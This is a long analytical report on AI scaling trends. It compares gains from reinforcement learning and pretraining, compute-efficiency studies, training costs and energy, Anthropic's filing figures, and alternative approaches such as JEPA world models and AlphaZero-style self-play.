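| Anthropic | July 2023 to September 2025 | Claude 2: 119.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 146.9 | 12 |
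| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 146.9 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | 22 |

Anthropic's rate did nearly double. OpenAI's change looks more like a one-time jump of 14 points when it introduced o1, followed by a steady climb. Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so, as nostalgebraist notes, it caught up and took the lead once both had.

Anthropic's timeline weakens the suggestion that reinforcement learning caused both breaks. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but the company's trend did not steepen for at least another seven months. nostalgebraist's proposal is about *large-scale* reinforcement learning, which could have started after the first reasoning model, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check.

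Another possible explanation is that some of Anthropic's speed-up came from using larger models, which is ordinary scaling. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress and found that it also fits a jump when the company moved to its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep. Epoch's scores are consistent with this explanation too. Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models gained about 18 points a year between August 2025 and July 2026, more than before but less than the 22 in the table, whose last entry is one of the larger models.

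### What critics and proponents make of it

Critics attribute the gains of reasoning models to a new training objective, introduced when the old one was bringing OpenAI very little improvement. GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on Epoch's index, while o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o with perhaps 1% more training compute. Ord adds that next-token prediction imitates people, whereas reinforcement learning has a record of finding solutions that people had not. Reinforcement learning in reasoning models resembles the learning from experience that Sutton recommends, except that it starts with a model trained on human text.

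Proponents reply that reinforcement learning draws out abilities that models gained in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls the mid-2023 experiments that convinced OpenAI it could train reasoning models, and describes the result as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already had. Dario Amodei, quoted in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, treats reinforcement learning as something new to scale on top of the pretraining that companies scaled from 2020 to 2023.

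This is partly a dispute over words. The scaling hypothesis is about known methods, and reinforcement learning was a known method long before GPT-3. The success of reasoning models does refute the narrower claim that next-token prediction alone would be enough, the claim Marcus usually attacks.

The claim that pretraining supplies the ability is easier to test. If it is right, the same reinforcement learning should achieve more on a better base model.

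### Changing one stage and keeping the other

Several companies have released a chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base model, or on base models with the same loss. Epoch's index shows how much the extra training and longer answers improved each reasoning model.

| Ordinary model | Index | Reasoning model | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
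| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |

Each of the three middle gains equals about a year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training, and DeepSeek made its gain within a month. The ordinary models had already had post-training, often including some reinforcement learning, so the table understates the total gain from post-training.

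The best evidence for the effect of the base model is in DeepSeek's paper on R1. Reinforcement learning alone took the company's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. Similar training, for more than 10,000 steps, took a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba to only 47.0%. In a later version of the paper, the researchers added that models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had made no real progress, because they began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. This is what the proponents' account predicts, but the models also differed in their training text, so size may not explain the whole gap. When the 32-billion-parameter model learned from solutions that R1 had written, it scored 72.6%, so it was large enough to reach that level, although reinforcement learning alone had not got it there.

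Coding models give a rougher comparison. Cognition, which makes coding agents, gave more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported the results in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-1.7 is Cognition's previous model, trained with an earlier version of the same recipe. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 (K3 after Cognition's training) |
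|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 27.3 |

With the starting model fixed, more reinforcement learning added 4.5 to 5.8 points. Switching to a stronger starting model added more on three of the four tests, since Kimi K3 beat SWE-1.7 even before Cognition trained K3. But Moonshot had already given K3 extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so pretraining can't explain all of its lead.

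In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but with up to hundreds of tries, the base models solved as many or more. In those experiments, reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already produce. Nvidia researchers then reported that a much longer run of reinforcement learning produced solutions that the base model never found, even with many tries. The proponents' account is therefore strongest for short training runs and probably incomplete for the very long ones that companies now use.

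### Does reinforcement learning scale as well?

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against compute per answer. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but Ord worked out that each spans about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

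The second line is half as steep, so by this estimate it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more compute per answer. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with that, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Earlier research suggested that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, has about the same effect as 1,000 times more compute per answer. Ord combines the two estimates and concludes that matching a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

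Companies have been able to afford such increases so far because the starting amounts were tiny. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining compute set at 1. He considers the values in the first two rows plausible for o1 and o3, but they are not known.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
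| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row improves the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. That took little extra compute in the second row but takes a lot by the fourth. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 put reinforcement learning at about half of the total, which is the third row. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that share, and that one more tenfold increase was possible with relatively little extra compute. According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had said in early 2025 that they could not keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same rate.

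Ord also points out how little the model learns from each attempt. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of human text, the length of a long attempt, would provide about 13,000 bits at GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code. Much of that is irrelevant detail, but the gap is still very large. The gap alone does not explain the slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same effect, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right without getting flatter. The line would flatten only if that multiple grew during training.

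The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that more compute per answer is often more cost-effective when a model can already solve a task, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers. But it is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read it off a few points on charts with no numbers. Better algorithms can also change how much a model gains from extra compute. In one comparison, at much smaller scale than o1, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek introduced. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of its bill.

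Epoch AI also disputes that longer answers will remain expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count, but it still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that such costs fall five- to tenfold a year, but notes that some of this decline comes from small, cheap models whose abilities benchmarks may overstate.

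Results from 2026 don't show that gains from reinforcement learning are running out. Microsoft AI kept its runs going for thousands of steps, with scores rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, and Cognition further improved a model that Moonshot had already trained heavily. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150.3 in October 2025, the month of Ord's essay, to 162.5 the following June, about 18 points a year. But OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again during those months, so we can't tell from the index whether reinforcement learning kept producing gains. Ord also describes a logarithmic rise, in which gains continue but each takes ten times as much training as the last.

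If Ord's rates are even roughly right, they strengthen the case for pretraining. Ten times more pretraining would be worth about as much as 1,000 times more reinforcement learning, so once the two stages cost the same, the next large investment should go into the base model. OpenAI's return to bigger pretraining runs in 2026 is consistent with having reached that point, but gw would also expect it if the company had finally got its large runs to work.

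## Could the same abilities be had with less compute?

Even if the next large investment should go into the base model, a developer can spend it on finding a better training method or better text rather than on more compute. Researchers measure such improvements as compute efficiency gains. A tenfold gain means that a newer method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The gains since 2019 have been large, and critics of scaling take them as a sign that the enormous runs were unnecessary.

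### Better text and better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much of the gains came from the training text and how much from the recipe, meaning the network design, optimiser and settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and an openly published recipe, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an early recipe with recent text, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

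They could not compare the models by loss, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on, and the training text was one of the things they varied. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were nearly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the 2025 recipe on 2025 text needs about 1/44 of the compute that the 2019 combination needed for the same score, which means the compute required halved roughly every 13 months.

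The training text had changed a great deal. OpenWebText, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

These runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different split in large runs. A small model has little capacity, so learning junk leaves less room for useful material. A large model has capacity to spare, and strict filtering could leave so little text that the model would have to repeat it for dozens of epochs. The leading companies also train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model's size, so strict filtering would hurt them even more.

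The recipes, however, probably matter more in large runs. Much of the research behind them aimed to stop big runs from failing, for instance by keeping the training signal from exploding or vanishing as it passes through many layers. Such a fix barely helps a small model that would have trained well without it. So the finding that text mattered about three times as much as recipes may not hold for a model like GPT-4.5.

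### Why an older study gave compute the larger share

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had asked how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from added compute. They gathered more than 200 results on two standard collections of test text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token counts for more each year:

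effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a starting year, and a and b are the fitted rates of improvement. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to about a 22,000-fold reduction. Developers also increased the compute they used about a million-fold over the same years, and that increase accounted for a little under two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

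Patel and Han do not contradict this, because they compared recipes and text at equal compute and so did not test the effect of adding compute. Their 12.0 and 3.7 are both part of what Ho and colleagues call algorithmic progress, since the yearly trend includes every improvement other than a larger model or more text.

The rates differ (8 months against 13), though the second falls within the first's interval. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the older study includes the switch to transformers around 2017 and that it measures progress at the amount of compute developers used each year, which kept rising.

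Ho and colleagues were wary of their total gain of 22,000 times. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times, and they wrote that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

### Methods that pay only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, separately and together. Combined, the improvements since the LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, had the same effect as using 7.9 times the compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and published efficiency gains cannot simply be multiplied together. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the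 total stayed below 100.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times for an easy target loss to 29 times for a harder one. Extending the fitted lines gave an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. With smaller gains from other changes, including correcting the over-sized models of 2020 to 2022, the total at 2023 levels was about 3,360 times.

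An advantage grows in this way when the two methods' scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) under the old method and as C^(−b) under the new one. The new method then matches the old with compute proportional to C^(a/b), so

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 25% larger than a, the exponent is 0.2, and every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about four.

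The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far longer learning to scale transformers than LSTMs. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a more direct check of the same effect, using a method that adds parameters to a model while it trains. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small runs, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run. Its loss matched the predicted curve or fell slightly below it, and the method's advantage over ordinary training grew with scale. By contrast, the advantage from better-filtered text stayed at the same multiple at every scale.

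A laboratory that can run only small experiments may therefore discard a method that would have worked well in a large run. Epoch AI argues that companies with little compute have more reason to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek's GRPO came from such a company, but testing whether a design still works at scale takes a lot of compute. The benefits of better algorithms are also uneven. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with 10^16 FLOP has gained perhaps 20 times from a decade of better algorithms, less than from better chips.

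| Study | What it separates | Years | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Algorithms from added compute | 2014 to 2023 | About 22,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains at small scale from gains at large scale | 2012 to 2023 | Under 100 times in small runs, about 3,360 at 2023 compute |
| Patel and Han | Text from recipes | 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 times from text, 3.7 from recipes |

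### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many parameters. Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

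Hooker had presented the same evidence in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), along with a chart of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. She attributes the smaller models' gains to cleaner data and to techniques that need little training compute, such as instruction training, chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

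The examples are real, but comparing parameter counts exaggerates the reduction in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it has about a twentieth of the parameters. That is still a large gain for models released seven months apart. BLOOM had only about two training tokens per parameter, so it was an example of the over-sizing error and easy to beat.

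The leaderboard chart has a different weakness. It compares the best small model with every large one, including badly trained ones, so the number of large models that the small one beats would rise even if the best large models kept their lead.

Meta's own models give a fairer comparison, because the company trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 on the same text. The larger model scored about 82% on MMLU and the smaller one 68%. Whatever made the small model efficient also helped the large one, and this is the main reply to Hooker. A developer that becomes 44 times more efficient can reach its old loss with 1/44 of the compute, or it can use the same compute and roughly halve its reducible loss, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. Labs have mostly taken the second option.

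In her 2024 essay, Hooker calls size "the most de-risked tool we have", because a company can plan a bigger training run by the quarter but cannot plan a discovery. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her more recent description of scaling laws as "murky or inconsistent" when used to predict performance on actual tasks. That description fits early attempts at such predictions, but forecasts made with hints have since done much better. Hooker's case is strongest against developers who only add parameters, as many did until 2022.

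### Learning from a larger model

Some small models are efficient because of distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger, stronger "teacher". These outputs include worked answers that the student might never have found on its own. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, did far better at mathematics after learning from R1's solutions than after its own reinforcement learning. Counting only the compute used to train the student understates the compute behind its abilities. A full account would include a share of the teacher's compute, though that share may be small because one teacher can train many students.

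Companies now distil their competitors' models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They list other ways a follower saves compute, such as reading publications, hearing rumours, or knowing that something is possible.

Large models can also improve the text that small ones learn from. The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, by having Llama-3 70B rate sample pages for educational value and training a classifier on the ratings. Some of the gain researchers credit to data therefore depends on someone having already trained a large model.

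These results don't show that distillation is necessary. Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-written text from its training data and still built a strong reasoning model, though it had a trillion parameters. None of the comparisons above shows a model trained with little compute matching the leading models across many kinds of task without relying on a larger model.

### What buyers get for a lower price

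People who only want to use a model can benefit from a small one, wherever its abilities came from. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of the leading ones at a sixth of the cost. Epoch AI found that frontier abilities typically take less than a year to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

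Amazon's Ergo, released with downloadable weights on 1 December 2026, is a recent example. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents, Ergo saves $90 over 100 tasks but fails 20 more of them, so it is the better buy if each extra failure costs the user less than $4.50. A programmer who must find and repair the mistakes by hand earns that in a few minutes. Ergo is clearly the better buy where a program can check each result at once and pass failures to the stronger model.

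Ergo's price is weak evidence of how much compute went into training it, since a company may set a low price to win customers or accept a smaller margin. The test also shows the value of the stronger model's extra ability. If the 20 tasks that only it can do are the hard ones, no number of cheap attempts with the weaker model will solve them.

More compute still brings some gains for the leading models. According to the news site Decrypt, in October 2026 Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The company also said its overall rate of progress had not sped up, although AI was writing most of its production code. This is a company's account of its own model, and it does not separate the effect of compute from that of investment, or the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. Still, it counts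 against the idea that the leading developers could now get the same results through better methods alone.

### What a training run costs

The leading American laboratories do not publish what their training runs cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give about $130 million, the middle about $400 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion.

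The best public clue for 2026 is Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by assuming that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. At 25% and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. Newer chips would lower that cost, and reinforcement learning would raise it because it uses chips less efficiently. The largest unreleased models may have cost far more.

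Either figure is small beside the companies' total spending. The table divides OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 according to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and they leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share could be higher because learning from the leaders let it skip experiments, but the share drops to about 12% without the company's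 video models, and Z.ai's share doesn't fit that explanation.

By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the split holds and final training runs still take a tenth of research compute, they will cost about $2.5 billion in 2026, or 5% of the total.

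If scaling wastes much compute, the waste has to be in research, because final training runs are too small a share of the spending for more efficient ones to save much. Most of the research money goes on finding out what to put into a run, and that work produces the efficiency gains. Some of it must be wasted, because the laboratories keep their results secret and so repeat one another's experiments. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over about a year and OpenAI spent $5 billion, but nobody knows how much MiniMax would have needed without leading laboratories to learn from.

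### Energy

The "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 objected to the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, and *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) extends the objection to the whole race for scale. A single training run uses a moderate amount of electricity. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.5 kilowatts per H100 at the end of 2024, so the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 comes to roughly 290 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 25,000 American homes use in a year.

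Training methods became more efficient between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but OpenAI's demand for power rose more than ninefold because it used the efficiency gains to do more. Its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 million homes. Better algorithms are therefore unlikely to reduce total energy use. About half of OpenAI's compute now answers users' requests, so much of the growth comes from uses other than training.

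### Whether customers are paying for it

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives the first detailed look at whether spending on compute pays off. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO* that the compute spending in this ratio includes the cost of training new models.

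Marcus had expected few customers to pay extra for the next very large model, and he was right about GPT-4.5. But models less than six months old earned Anthropic more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers were paying for the newest models, whether the improvement came from compute, algorithms or post-training. Lorica also sees a risk in this figure, because each expensive generation has only a short time to earn back its cost before customers move on.

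Anthropic's compute commitments are much larger than its revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts about $630 billion in compute deals, and Anthropic must pay for about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. A revised filing a week later put planned spending at more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. A more efficient training method alone would not leave that capacity idle, since Anthropic could use the capacity to train better models or serve more people. A fall in demand could leave it idle, and the company says much of its revenue is not under long-term contract.

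## What have the routes that avoid language models achieved?

AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs together raised about $3 billion in 2026 to build alternatives to language models. That is a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, but it is enough to test their ideas seriously. The founders disagree about what next-token prediction lacks, so each company is trying a different approach.

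### Predicting a summary of the future

LeCun, AMI Labs' executive chairman, objects to what language models predict. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that predicts pixels must guess details that the earlier frames don't determine, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a model penalised for its squared error on each pixel does best by drawing a faint ball in both places. In its launch text, which appears in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI conceded that predicting raw data has been "astonishingly successful" for language but argued that it works badly for cameras and other sensors.

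LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing material. Meta's version for video, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, learns by minimising

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

- x is a video clip with some patches hidden, and y is the same clip with nothing hidden.
- E is the encoder, a network that turns a clip into lists of numbers called a representation.
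- P is the predictor. It uses the representation of the visible patches, and a marker Δ for the position of the hidden ones, to predict the representation of the hidden patches.
- Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which supplies the right answer.
- ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and that answer.

The encoder can lower this loss by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot predict, such as the leaves. It could also bring the loss to zero by giving every clip the same representation, but it would then learn nothing. Training therefore adjusts only E and P directly, while Ē is a running average of past versions of E. The drawback is that the same loss can mean different things for two JEPA encoders, because each has different targets.

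Meta trained the encoder, with up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. It then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor learned how the arm's movements change the representation of the scene. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The software samples many possible movements, predicts the result of each, and samples again around those that come closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the software plans again from the new scene.

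Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
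| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, but for the longer task it received three goal pictures in turn, and the first showed the cup already in the gripper. It needed 16 seconds to plan each movement. Nvidia's Cosmos, which plans by generating video, needed four minutes, so a task of 18 movements would take it over an hour.

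These results are good for 62 hours of robot data, but far from what a household robot would need. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Prediction errors also accumulate when the robot plans many steps ahead.

AMI's latest research addresses that second weakness. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead in a more abstract space than the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below. This repeats down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements. In a simulated maze that a four-legged "ant" has to cross, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The upper levels kept the ant's position, which is needed to plan a route, and dropped the pose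 of its legs.

Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered the maze score to 63%, and a three-level version did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training examples. All four planning environments were simulations with a fixed camera, although Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on real robot video and found that its offline plans improved.

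AMI raised its $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to the market research firm Sacra. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) found that, as of late November, AMI had published papers and code but released no product, hosted model or developer interface. LeCun said in October that a first product was coming soon. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from his circle that support the theory behind JEPA and show that current models are brittle.

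### World models have scaling laws too

World models need scale as well. At Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Every model used the same frozen encoder, which made their losses comparable. The error on unfamiliar recordings followed

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

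where C is the training compute and the other letters are fitted constants. E is a floor, as in the Chinchilla formula. If γ were zero this would be an ordinary power law, and a non-zero γ lets the slope change as compute grows.

Models with lower error also planned better. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP solved object-handling tasks. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often dropped it. These gains look much like the abilities that appeared in larger language models, and they took about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute.

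The law holds for a particular recipe, since an earlier encoder did not give predictable scaling. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) attributes this work to AMI, but Meta produced it. Mahmoud Assran, one of its senior researchers, has since joined AMI.

Unlike LeCun's models, those from World Labs generate images, video and three-dimensional scenes directly. The company announced its new model in *Atlas* (2026), reporting that performance improves with training compute and that it expects this to continue. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, and the video they need is much harder to collect than text.

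World models therefore support the claim that compute should go into learning from video and action, but offer little support for the broader claim that scale itself is the mistake. This work has not avoided language models entirely, because Meta attached one to V-JEPA 2 to make it answer questions about videos.

### Learning from what an action causes

Sutton thinks the problem is the source of the data. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person did in some situation but not what its own actions would have caused, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction does not change the world.

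Text does record many consequences, which is how GPT-3.5 could predict what happens to an object on a moving table. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also gives a model feedback on its own attempts. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical rules is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. He also stressed that a deployed language model does not learn from unexpected events. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it cannot use information from one conversation in the next unless someone saves that information in the prompt.

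AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best example of what he recommends. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. For each position, its network produced a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of the final result. A search then looked ahead along promising lines and produced a better set of move probabilities, π(a). AlphaZero played itself this way, recorded the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and adjusted the network to lower

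(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term trains the network to judge positions. The second has the same form as a language model's loss, except that the target comes from AlphaZero's own search rather than from human-written text. (DeepMind also added a small penalty on large parameters.) As the network improved, its searches found better moves, which gave it better games to learn from.

After playing 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second. DeepMind had already trained a Go program only by self-play, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version was first trained on human games, so its loss fits Sutton's claim that people who begin with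 human knowledge get locked into it.

Chess suits this method unusually well because the rules supply a perfect simulator, games are short and everyone agrees who won. Nobody has such a simulator for running a hospital or holding a conversation. DeepMind's later MuZero learned to predict what it needed to plan without being given the rules, but it still played games with clear scores.

David Silver, who led this work, founded Ineffable Intelligence to extend it to general intelligence without imitating human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and has hired researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It had no product when Transformer profiled it in 2026. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence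 bet on Google Cloud*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer, but its approach still relies on a lot of compute. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games, and a learner that must explore an environment less orderly than a board game will probably need many more.

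### How much experience a learner needs

People learn from far less experience than any of these systems do. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation.

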